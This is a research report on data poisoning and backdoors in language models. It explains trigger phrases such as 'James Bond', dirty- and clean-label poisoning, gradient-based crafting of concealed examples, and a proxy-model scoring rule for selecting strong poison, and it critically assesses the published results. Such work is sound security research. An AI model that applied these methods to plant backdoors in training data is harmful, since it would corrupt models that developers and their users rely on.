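# Black-box data poisoning of language models by selecting training examples

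## Triggers, poisoned examples and what the attacker can see

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer never intended. In one much-studied variety, the unwanted behaviour, called a backdoor, stays hidden until the input contains a particular phrase, style or condition, called the trigger. The attacker does not touch the model itself, because the developer does all the training, on data that looks sound.

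Data poisoning predates language models. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoors followed in 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels, so that the classifier put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen. Some researchers also use the term "poisoning" when the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call that model poisoning and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that work through the data alone, which are the subject of this report.

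Most backdoor experiments draw their poisoned examples at random from a pool of suitable texts, but a real attacker can select them. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three test settings. The attack worked on 3% to 80% of test inputs, depending on which examples were used. A developer who tests only random draws can therefore badly underestimate the danger. To select examples, though, an attacker needs a way to tell strong ones from weak ones, usually without seeing the victim model, which is the model the developer will train on the poisoned data. How much the attacker can see is harder to define than the usual labels suggest.

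### Where outsiders enter the training data

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of one) across billions or trillions of tokens of text. Much of that text comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries can easily manipulate this source. An attacker can post a page without breaking into any system, and the page becomes training data if a crawler collects it and no filter removes it.

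Attackers had already crudely poisoned Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay when Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wrote *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty data, including code full of logic errors, to hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers want to damage models in general, so their data carries no trigger and plants no backdoor. When the campaign began, it was unclear how many sites would join or whether the companies could filter out the data. The campaign does show that some people want to poison training data and that trying it this way takes almost no resources.

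A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow them, using examples that pair a request with a good response. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes where such examples came from at the time. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source datasets, OpenAI's InstructGPT used prompts that customers had typed into the company's web interface, and the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to contribute. Paid contractors also supply examples, and Souly and colleagues think an adversary could infiltrate them, though they add that the practicalities are less well studied than those of poisoning the web.

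Preference training usually comes after that. Annotators compare two answers to the same request, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A poisoned example here is a tampered comparison, for instance one in which the worse answer is marked as preferred. Souly and colleagues list RLHF among the stages at which earlier researchers had planted backdoors. The annotators may be outsiders, and some preference datasets are public. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a public preference dataset in the complete training pipeline they built for their experiments.

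Researchers differ on how exposed these later stages are. Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data (everything after pretraining) is usually private and safe, so their attacker can poison only web data. Muhamed and colleagues write that developers routinely use third-party data for fine-tuning, which is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The first view is probably right about large laboratories with closed pipelines, and the second about small firms that adapt an open model with a downloaded dataset. This difference affects how far results generalise, because the main experiments on choosing poisoned examples have tampered with fine-tuning data.

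### How a few examples create a trigger

Suppose a company trains a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker wants it to label every review that mentions James Bond as positive. Wallace and colleagues used the name as a trigger in 2020, and Wan and colleagues later reused it.

During training, the model predicts a label for each review. The training procedure compares the prediction with the given label and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that label slightly more probable next time. These adjustments increase the influence of whatever features of the text help to predict the label. In ordinary data, the name James Bond appears in both positive and negative reviews, so it predicts little. If an attacker adds a hundred reviews that mention Bond, all labelled "positive", the name becomes a useful predictor. If the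 association grows strong enough, it outweighs the rest of the text, and the model labels a review positive even if it calls the latest Bond film a tedious mess. The model handles reviews that don't mention Bond much as before, because they don't trigger the association.

A trigger can affect tasks that the attacker never poisoned. Wan and colleagues trained models on ten datasets, five of which contained poisoned examples, and tested them on thirteen other classification tasks, from product reviews to hate-speech detection. With 100 falsely labeled poisoned examples in the training data, the model classified 92.8% of negative texts as positive when they mentioned James Bond.

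False labels make this a dirty-label attack. The attacker may take a scathing review of a Bond film and mark it positive. In a clean-label attack every label is correct, so only favourable reviews can be marked positive. The dirty-label attack is stronger because the name is almost the only thing in a scathing review that could account for a positive label, whereas in a favourable review the word "wonderful" already accounts for it. With 100 clean-label examples, the figure in the same experiments was 55.6%. But correct labels pass a human check, and Wan and colleagues observe that the clean-label attack keeps working even if the developer discards the submitted labels and assigns new ones.

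The term "clean-label" has two definitions. NIST defines it by what the attacker can do, which is submit texts that somebody else labels. Fendley and colleagues define it by whether a human labeller would give the same label. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when a labeller makes a mistake or when an attacker who controls the labels keeps them correct. Here, "clean-label" means that the labels are correct, whoever assigned them.

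Even correctness can be hard to establish. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used a language model to rewrite reviews in a distinctive style, which served as the trigger, and then asked people whether the labels still fitted. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk barely beat chance, even on the original reviews, so the researchers hired five graduate students instead. For a summary or a chat reply, there is often no single correct answer to compare against, and Fendley and colleagues warn that a vocabulary built for classifiers fits generative models imperfectly.

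A trigger need not be a phrase, as the rewritten reviews show, and can also be a condition on the request. Muhamed and colleagues trained a shopping agent that bought one particular expensive item whenever a user asked for sneakers. This fits a broad definition of a backdoor as any learned behaviour that appears when the trigger is present and otherwise stays hidden, no matter who supplies the trigger. The standard definition is narrower. NIST holds that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time, on the assumption that the attacker inserts the trigger in both. The paper by You and colleagues draws the same line and classes the 2020 James Bond attack as plain poisoning. The broad definition makes more sense, because ordinary reviewers mention James Bond without an attacker planting the name. Hu and colleagues regard triggers that arise naturally,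 in their case file paths that contain a company's name, as more dangerous because the user's own request can set them off.

### Measuring an attack

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples. The poison rate is their share of the training data:

$$\text{poison rate}=\frac{|D_{\text{poison}}|}{|D_{\text{train}}|}$$

Here $D_{\text{train}}$ includes the poisoned examples. You et al. divide by the clean data alone, which makes hardly any difference at 1% and a modest one at higher rates. The choice of unit causes more trouble, because some authors count examples and others count tokens, and the same attack can sound tiny or large depending on which the abstract reports. The James Bond experiments used 100 poisoned examples in a training set of roughly 5,000, a rate of about 2%.

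Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and gave the larger ones proportionately more clean text. Adding 250 poisoned documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the researchers had kept the percentage constant, as earlier work did, they would have used over twenty times as many documents to attack the largest model, and large models would have looked much safer than they were. Absolute numbers also help when comparing papers. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, while the 250 documents held about 420,000. The two attacks had very different aims, so the comparison shows only that a small percentage need not be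 a small amount of text.

Whether an attack worked is a matter for the attack success rate, or ASR. In the notation of Muhamed and colleagues, lightly adapted:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[f_S(\tau(x))\ \text{shows the target behaviour}\big]$$

The poison set $S$ contains all the poisoned examples used together, and $f_S$ is the model after training on the clean data plus $S$. $T$ is a collection of inputs held out of training, and $\tau$ inserts the trigger into an input. The bracket equals 1 if the model then does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise, so the ASR is the fraction of inputs with the trigger on which the attack succeeds.

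For the film example, Wallace and colleagues took 100 negative sentences and replaced the central noun phrase with the trigger, so that "This movie is boring" became a complaint about a Bond film. If the poisoned model labels 49 of them positive, the ASR is 49%. The test uses only negative sentences because a positive label on a favourable review would not show that the poison worked. Even a clean model misreads some negative sentences, so Wallace and colleagues also reported its error rate on the same 100. The poison's effect is the difference between the two rates. Other tasks need a different criterion of success. Fendley and colleagues let the criterion take any value between 0 and 1, which suits behaviours that vary by degree, such as how insulting a reply is.

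An ASR on its own can mislead. A model that answers "positive" to everything scores 100% on the test just described, but it has no backdoor, and its developer would soon notice that it is broken. Researchers therefore report accuracy on ordinary inputs alongside the ASR. In the sentiment experiments of Wallace and colleagues, this accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7% at worst. For their 4-billion-parameter models, Hu and colleagues found a benchmark average of 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without. Souly and colleagues add a stricter check, near-trigger accuracy, which uses a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. For example, a model with a precise James Bond backdoor should still classify reviews of a James Brown concert correctly.

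NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance shows up in the usual metrics. A well-made backdoor leaves those metrics unchanged because standard test sets rarely contain the trigger, so defenders can't treat an undiminished benchmark score as evidence that a model is clean.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the attacker can only submit data. Hu and colleagues assume such an attacker, who adds documents to the pretraining corpus without knowing the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the mix of clean data or how the developer will later turn the model into an agent. This attacker gets no feedback on whether a document was well chosen.

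An attacker can do better with a proxy, a different model that the attacker can run and whose outputs stand in for the victim's. The attacker starts with a large pool of reviews that mention Bond, uses the proxy to score how likely each one is to be positive, and puts the highest-scoring reviews in the poison set. This is pointwise scoring, meaning each review is scored separately. The method depends on how closely the proxy resembles the victim, since a text that strongly affects one model may not affect another in the same way.

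An attacker can remove some of that guesswork with trial runs. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads data and can query the resulting model but never sees its weights. An attacker who expects the victim to start from the same base model can fine-tune it on one poison set, measure the ASR, and then try another. Muhamed and colleagues call each such cycle an oracle query and used these queries to choose poison sets for the trillion-parameter model Kimi-K2.5. Because each trial measures a whole poison set, it also allows set-level selection, which accounts for how examples reinforce or duplicate one another. However, every measurement requires a complete fine-tuning run.

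At the highest level of access, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute its gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the model's error. The attacker can use gradients to calculate how a given training example would change the model, instead of inferring this from outputs or finding out by trial.

### Hard cases for the word "black-box"

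Security researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge with three terms. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query the finished model. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and NIST's examples include one who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

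Papers on selecting poisoned examples use "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Wan et al. rank candidates partly by a proxy model's predictions and call their attack black-box because the attacker has no access to the victim's weights. You et al. also rank candidates by a model's predictions without access to the victim's parameters or gradients, but they call the ranking grey-box because it exploits knowledge of the victim's model type. They reserve "black-box" for the version without ranking. The two attackers have much the same information. In Wan et al., the proxy is an instruction-tuned model that the attacker trains, and the paper describes it as "related to the target model", which implies that the attacker has some idea of what the target is. Under the official definitions, the attack by You et al. is grey-box, and the one by Wan et al. probably is too.

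This report adopts a more useful definition, under which an attack is black-box if the attacker never sees the victim's weights or gradients. Anything else the attacker knows must be stated separately. Both rankings are black-box by this definition, and so are trial runs through a fine-tuning service, although an attacker who has identified the victim's base model knows much more than NIST's definition of black-box allows.

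The attacker's knowledge of the training data is the clearest example of an assumption that needs to be stated separately. Wan and colleagues find their candidates by searching the training sets they later poison, and You and colleagues train their ranking classifier on the clean data. Both attackers have therefore seen much of the data the victim will train on. This is realistic for public collections, which anyone can download, but not for a company's private data. Trial runs have the same problem, because each one fine-tunes a model on clean data plus a poison set, so the attacker needs the clean data or a fair substitute. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers also assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Success rates obtained under these assumptions may well overstate what a stranger who posts text on the web could achieve.

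The last hard case is gradient-based attacks, which can be black-box if the attacker trains a proxy model and computes gradients on that, without access to the victim's weights or gradients. Wallace and colleagues did this, as did Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) in *Winter Soldier*. Muhamed and colleagues, however, class the gradient methods in their comparison as needing the victim's internals. Attacks that compute gradients on a proxy need its full internals, whereas ranking methods need only its outputs.

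| Study | What guides the attacker | What the attacker knows about the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No feedback from any model | Neither the architecture nor the data mixture |
| Wan and colleagues | A proxy's outputs | A related kind of model; the training sets to be poisoned |
| You and colleagues | A clean classifier's outputs | Model type; the clean data |
| Muhamed and colleagues | ASR measured in trial runs | The base model; clean data for the trials |
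| Wallace and colleagues | Gradients of the attacker's own models | Architecture; clean training examples |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Gradients of the attacker's own model | Architecture and tokenizer |

### Crafting examples with gradients

The gradient methods show what the simpler rankings are a substitute for. An attacker who could compute anything would face a problem with two layers. The inner layer is ordinary training, in which the developer finds weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss (a measure of error) on all the data, clean and poisoned. The outer layer belongs to the attacker, who wants the poison set that makes the resulting model misbehave as much as possible:

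$$\min_{D_{\text{poison}}}\ L_{\text{adv}}\Big(D_{\text{adv}};\ \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}};\,\theta)\Big)$$

$D_{\text{adv}}$ is a set of texts that contain the trigger, such as negative sentences about Bond, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the model gives them the label the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would mean training a model to completion for every change the attacker considers. Wallace and colleagues replaced the full training with a single training step and computed how changing the poisoned example would change the result of that step. Since a training step already uses a gradient, this means taking the gradient of a gradient, which is why the method is called "second-order".

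An attacker cannot change a word slightly, the way they can slightly brighten a pixel in an image. The search therefore uses the gradient only to rank possible replacements, and it swaps one token at a time.

All this effort was meant to conceal the poisoned examples. A developer who notices that the model misclassifies Bond reviews will search the training data for "James Bond", so the authors required that the poisoned examples share no token with the trigger. One such example is "J flows brilliant is great". Fifty concealed examples gave an ASR of 49% for the Bond trigger, compared with 100% for fifty that contained the phrase. Controlling what a language model writes proved harder. After fine-tuning on 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the model's continuations about the Apple iPhone were negative.

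Because the attacker doesn't know the victim model's weights, Wallace and colleagues averaged over several models they had trained from different random starting points, then measured success on newly trained victim models. They assumed that the attacker used the correct architecture, arguing that an attacker can usually guess it.

Bouaziz and colleagues applied the gradient approach to pretraining so that a dataset's owner can find out whether somebody has trained a model on it without permission. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, then crafts texts that push a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. The pair itself never appears in the data. With less than 0.005% of tokens poisoned, a model of 1.4 billion parameters reproduced the secret responses so well that the probability of a chance match was below $10^{-55}$. This test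 checks only whether the model learned the secret, which is easier to achieve than a high ASR. The crafted texts worked across three model sizes, but they were not tested on a victim model with a different tokenizer. They are also gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier flagged every one. The owner also has to train a language model before crafting the texts.

Two years earlier, Wan and colleagues had already decided against gradient methods. They wanted to poison models of up to 11 billion parameters that learned many tasks at once, and they judged higher-order gradient methods computationally intractable at that size. The sentiment classifier in the 2020 experiments, RoBERTa Base, has about 125 million parameters. Instead of composing poisoned text, they searched for it in a large body of existing sentences. Their method scores each sentence by combining a proxy model's predictions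 with a count of the trigger phrase, then keeps the sentences that score highest. The attacker can no longer tailor every word, but each candidate requires only one prediction from a model the attacker already has.

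## Scoring each candidate with another model's predictions

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a way to select poisoned examples by a model's behaviour. The attacker trains a model on a small part of the candidate pool and counts "forgetting events", the times the model gets an example wrong after having learned it. The attacker keeps the examples that the model forgets most often, adds fresh candidates and trains again. In 2023, Wan and colleagues brought this kind of selection to instruction-tuned language models, using a rule that takes far less computation because it requires no training on poisoned data.

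Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add roughly 50 to 500 poisoned examples to a much larger training set and who wants the model to mishandle any text that mentions the trigger, whatever the task. They call an instruction-tuned model "a single point of failure" because millions of people may use the same one for many different purposes.

Whether an attacker could get that far depends on who checks the data. The 1,616 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) came from 88 volunteers and students. An automatic test looked for duplicate examples and badly unbalanced labels. One or two experts then reviewed each task, typically over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers commented on the English instructions. But the reviewers' job was to make sure the instructions were clear and sufficient, and a task held about 3,100 examples on average, so they could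 plausibly have missed a few dozen odd ones. Commercial models may be harder to poison. Wan and colleagues concede that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only a small fraction of the queries its users submitted, so an attacker's text would probably never have entered the training set.

### A classifier that counts words

To work out what makes a poisoned example strong, Wan and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a much simpler victim, a linear classifier over word counts. It ignores word order, except that a short phrase such as "James Bond" can count as a single item. Each item $i$ in the vocabulary has a weight $w_i$, positive if the item suggests a favourable text and negative if it suggests an unfavourable one. The classifier multiplies each weight by $x_i$, the number of times the item occurs, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

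$$z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_{|V|}x_{|V|},\qquad p(\text{positive}\mid x)=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of $z=0$ gives a probability of one half, and large positive or negative scores give probabilities near 1 or 0. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, gives an example of a similar classifier, which uses six features of a film review. A review that calls the writing "second-rate" but praises the cast scores $z=0.833$, which gives it a 70% probability of being positive.

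The attacker wants training to give the trigger a large positive weight, $w_T$. Every poisoned example carries the label "positive", and the loss on such an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label:

$$L=-\log\sigma(z)=\log\left(1+e^{-z}\right)$$

The effect of the trigger's weight on this loss has two parts. A small increase in $z$ changes the loss at the rate

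$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=-\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

and a small increase in $w_T$ changes $z$ at the rate $x_T$, because the text contains the trigger $x_T$ times. Multiplying the two gives the gradient on the trigger's weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=-\frac{x_T}{1+e^{z}}$$

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the minus sign means that $w_T$ goes up, and $x_T/(1+e^z)$ determines by how much. The textbook gives a more general form of this result. The gradient on any weight is the predicted probability minus the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), multiplied by that feature's count. For a text labelled positive, the size of that difference is $1-\sigma(z)$, which equals $1/(1+e^z)$.

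$z$ covers the whole text, including the trigger. But the trigger's weight is close to zero at the start of training, because a name like James Bond predicts little in ordinary data, so $z$ is initially effectively the score for the rest of the text.

Suppose a review mentions Bond once. If the rest of it is warm, with $z=2$, the classifier already gives the label "positive" a probability of 88%, so the size of the gradient is only $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12. If the rest is scathing, with $z=-2$, and the attacker has labelled it positive anyway, the size is about 0.88, more than seven times as large. Mentioning Bond three times in the warm review triples its effect to 0.36, still well short of the scathing one. Making the scathing review harsher adds little, since $z=-4$ gives only 0.98. The error can never exceed 1, but the formula sets no upper limit on the number of mentions.

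The calculation covers a single training step. As training goes on, the trigger's weight rises and the model begins to score the poisoned text as positive, which weakens the text's effect. For the scathing review, the gradient falls from 0.88 to 0.5 when $w_T$ reaches 2, and to 0.12 when it reaches 4. At that weight, a single mention of Bond makes the model classify any review that would otherwise score above −4 as positive. The warm review's gradient starts at 0.12 and shrinks from there, so it never raises the weight much.

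Training also changes the weights of the other words in the text. In the textbook chapter's worked example, a classifier with all its weights at zero learns from one positive review containing three favourable words and two unfavourable ones. Both features gain positive weight, 0.15 for the favourable words and 0.10 for the unfavourable ones. A poisoned review that calls a Bond film tedious will likewise make the classifier treat "tedious" as slightly positive. Training on unpoisoned reviews that contain "tedious" then corrects this, but few of them contain the trigger, so the trigger keeps its new weight.

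### From the gradient to a scoring rule

The derivation reduces the strength of a poisoned example to the number of mentions and the probability that the classifier gives to "positive". Any model that can classify the text can supply such a probability. Wan and colleagues therefore drop the linear classifier at this point and use their proxy model. Their score for a candidate $x$ is

$$\phi(x)=\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{count}(x))-\mathrm{Norm}(p(\text{positive}\mid x))$$

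Here $\mathrm{count}(x)$ is the number of times the trigger appears in $x$, and $p$ is the proxy model's probability. $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales each quantity so that its lowest value in the corpus becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The attacker takes the candidates with the highest $\phi$, which are texts that mention the trigger often and that the proxy model predicts to be negative.

The rule follows the derivation only loosely. In the linear classifier, the number of mentions multiplies the error, whereas $\phi$ adds a rescaled count to a rescaled (and reversed) probability. The two can rank candidates differently. Consider an invented pool of four favourable reviews:

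| Review | Mentions of the trigger | Proxy's probability of "positive" | $\phi$ | Mentions × (1 − probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | −1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| D | 2 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The scoring rule ranks C first and the gradient formula ranks D first, but under both, A, a gushing review with one mention, is nearly useless. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the most extreme texts in the pool. If someone adds a text that contains the trigger 21 times, the difference between one mention and three shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the ranking of C, D and B reverses to B, D and C. Wan and colleagues describe their method as "simple and principled". It is simple, but the principle applies to a word-counting classifier, and only an experiment can show whether it carries over to a language model with billions of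 weights.

Few texts in an ordinary dataset mention James Bond, so Wan and colleagues built the candidate pool by using name-recognition software to replace people's names in existing datasets with the trigger. One resulting passage, about a Chopin society, refers to recordings of James Bond's works. They inserted the trigger into the test inputs the same way. The poisoned examples may therefore resemble the test inputs more closely than an attacker's texts would resemble real users' texts.

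For a dirty-label attack, the rule selects strongly negative texts, and the attacker relabels them as positive. One of the paper's examples names James Bond three times in a row before complaining of a lack of "energy or tension". For a clean-label attack, the pool contains only texts labelled positive, and the rule selects those that the proxy model classifies as negative. Many of these are mislabelled negative texts, because when a capable model's prediction differs from a label, the label is often wrong. Wan and colleagues removed these by hand. The remaining texts were often only marginally positive, such as the greeting "Hey James Bond!" The clean-label attack therefore needs a person as well as a proxy model, and it relies on texts whose correct label is debatable. The selected examples also tend to have a high loss, which defenders can look for.

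### Poisoning five datasets to affect thirteen others

In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model to give a favourable label to any text that mentions the trigger, such as "positive" for a product review, or "not toxic" or "not a threat" for an online comment. A moderation system built on the poisoned model might therefore let abuse through if it mentioned the trigger name.

Wan and colleagues made their victim models by instruction-tuning T5, an openly available language model, with the recipe that Wang and colleagues had used to build Tk-Instruct. The models had between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Tk-Instruct was strong for its time, and its largest version outperformed InstructGPT, which had 16 times as many parameters, by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on unseen English tasks. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the model's answer.

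Half of the ten training datasets concerned sentiment and half toxicity, and each held about 500 examples. Wan and colleagues spread the poisoned examples evenly over three sentiment datasets (two of film reviews, one from the review site Yelp) and two toxicity datasets, so an attack with 100 poisoned examples put 20 in each. Of the thirteen test datasets, four concerned sentiment in texts about products, food and tweets, and nine concerned toxicity, such as hate speech, threats and insults. For each test dataset, the researchers inserted "James Bond" into texts with a negative label and measured how often the model classified them as positive.

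The 92.8% misclassification rate for 100 dirty-label examples is the 3-billion-parameter model's average over the thirteen tasks. The highest rates for the 3- and 11-billion-parameter models were close to 100%. Adding more poisoned examples generally raised the rate, but not in every run, and the 11-billion-parameter model gave an erratic result with 200. When Wan and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter experiment three times and averaged the results, most of the irregularity disappeared. The poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test inputs.

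Clean-label poisoning worked less well and needed more examples. The researchers found that it took at least 100 to have much effect. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. In a training set of about 5,000, however, 400 examples are 7% or 8% of the data, which is a lot for an outsider to contribute unnoticed.

Other triggers also worked, including several from Wallace and colleagues. One of these was "this talentless actor", which would normally count against a film. A hundred poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat it as a sign of a favourable text. The attack also worked in reverse, with a misclassification rate of 81% when the researchers used "James Bond" as a negative trigger.

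These high numbers aren't evidence that selection works, because in 2020 Wallace and colleagues had already reached 100% for every trigger they tried, using fifty unselected examples and a poison rate below 0.1%. Mislabelled texts that openly contain the trigger are very effective on a single task. Wan and colleagues added the finding that the effect spreads to tasks the attacker hadn't poisoned, though some of those tasks were similar to poisoned ones. Two of the held-out tasks were to judge whether a comment is toxic or insulting, and the attacker had poisoned datasets for the same two questions about other comments.

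### Making any task fail

A second experiment tested how far the poisoning spreads across a much wider range of tasks. The attacker wants the model to fail at any task when the trigger appears, such as translating, summarising or answering a question, rather than to bias its judgements. Wan and colleagues used the task split from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, with 756 tasks for training and 119 held out. (The paper's abstract refers to "hundreds" of held-out tasks.) The held-out tasks belong to categories that do not occur in training, so this is a stricter test of generalisation than the one with thirteen classification tasks.

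Since no single label suits every task, the researchers tried two kinds of false output. Each poisoned example paired a text containing the trigger with a random word in one version and with the trigger phrase itself in the other. They then inserted the trigger into test inputs and measured how far the model's scores fell. Even an unpoisoned model loses 8.1 points in this test, because replacing the names in a document makes some reference answers wrong.

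Training the model to repeat the trigger caused an average drop of 39.3 points, and random words caused a drop of 20.0. Question rewriting, the worst-hit category, lost almost 70 ROUGE-L points. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly above the unpoisoned model's 46.24.

The poisoned examples were meant to teach the model to repeat "James Bond", but it tended to produce a single character or stop at once. Its answers to inputs with the trigger averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model. The attack had a poor success rate if the target behaviour is repetition, but it worked well as sabotage. The drop in score measures the damage but not the attacker's control, so these figures are hard to compare with the misclassification rates.

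How widely the attacker spread the poison mattered a great deal. Wan and colleagues held the poison count at 756 and varied the number of training tasks that contained poisoned examples:

| Poisoned training tasks | Drop in score when the trigger appears |
|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5 points, depending on the run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0 points, depending on the run |

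The attack had little effect on held-out tasks when all the poison was in two tasks. Its effect was unpredictable with 18 poisoned tasks and consistently severe with 36. This is probably because a model can treat a strange pattern in two tasks as a peculiarity of those tasks, whereas poisoned examples from 36 tasks have only the trigger in common. The amount of poison mattered much less once it was spread out, and five poisoned examples per task still caused a drop of 38.8 points.

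This is moderately good news for developers, because someone who corrupts only one or two datasets may do little harm elsewhere, however many examples they add. In a collection like *Super-NaturalInstructions*, where each task is reviewed separately, poisoning 36 tasks would take far more effort than poisoning two. This is less reassuring if many datasets come from the same source or are handled by the same contractor.

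Wan and colleagues say they used the same scoring method to select these poisoned examples. They compared different outputs, numbers of poisoned examples and numbers of tasks, but did not compare selected texts with random ones. Their results therefore concern how the attacker distributes and labels the poison, and don't show whether the scoring contributed anything.

### Selected examples against random ones

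Only one comparison in the paper tests the scoring rule itself. It is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Wan and colleagues poisoned the ten-dataset training set with 100 dirty-label examples, once choosing them with the rule and once at random, and reported the average misclassification rate for each group of held-out tasks:

| Held-out tasks | Random examples | Selected examples |
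|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (4 tasks) | 83.8% | 69.2% |
| Toxicity (9 tasks) | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| All 13, weighted equally | 51.9% | 70.2% |

The paper gives the toxicity figures in the opposite order to the sentiment figures, but it also says that random examples had "a low impact" on toxicity tasks, which makes sense only if 37.7% is the figure for random choice. The averages in the last row follow from the other two rows.

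Random examples did better on sentiment by almost 15 points, and selected examples did better on toxicity by 33 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that the rule is worth using because it spreads the poison more evenly across datasets, particularly since the toxicity datasets are more varied. That conclusion is reasonable for an attacker who cares about all thirteen tasks, but one who cared only about product reviews would have done better choosing examples at random.

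The overall advantage of 18 points also depends on the mix of tests, which included nine toxicity tasks and four sentiment tasks. If those numbers had been reversed, with the same rates in each group, both methods would have averaged just under 70%. The ablation therefore suggests that the choice of examples affects which tasks a backdoor works on, but it doesn't show that selection makes the attack stronger in general.

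There is little evidence for even that claim. The paper does not state which model size the ablation used or how many times the researchers ran it. Selected examples produced 69.2% in one group and 70.7% in the other, and no weighted average of those two can equal the 92.8% that the paper reports in its main result for 100 dirty-label examples. The ablation must have differed in the model, the run or some other part of the set-up.

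If it was a single run, luck could account for much of the gap. The erratic result with 200 poisoned examples shows that runs varied in this experiment, and later work found much larger swings. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes three poisoned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained with 25 poisoned examples but a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 31.2 percentage points. Two of the three runs exceeded 90%, so the third must have been below about 32%. With variation this large, comparing two selection methods using one run each could show a gap of about 60 points even if the methods were equally effective.

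Another reason to repeat random draws is that one random set can work much better than another. In one setting that Muhamed and colleagues tested, 82% of random four-example poison sets had no success, yet the best of 1,500 reached 39%. With 100 examples, good and bad picks should partly cancel out, so chance probably mattered less in the 2023 ablation, but one pair of figures isn't enough to tell how much. Muhamed and colleagues cite the earlier paper but don't test its scoring rule, so their much stronger evidence that selection matters doesn't settle whether this rule works.

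Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because the selected examples repeated the trigger more often than the random ones and the proxy model also scored them as more negative. Either property could have helped the backdoor transfer to the toxicity tasks, and either could have weakened it on sentiment. Texts that name James Bond three times in a sentence may have taught the model something about repetition that didn't apply to normal reviews, while random negative reviews closely resembled the ones in the test. The paper doesn't explain the loss on sentiment, and testing this explanation would require an ablation that removes the trigger count and the predicted probability separately.

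The ablation gives little support to Wan and colleagues' broader claim that "linear models can approximate LMs". They base the claim on the fact that a rule derived from a word-counting classifier produced effective poison for a language model. If the approximation were good, the selected examples should have beaten random poison on both kinds of task, but they did worse on the kind where random poison worked best.

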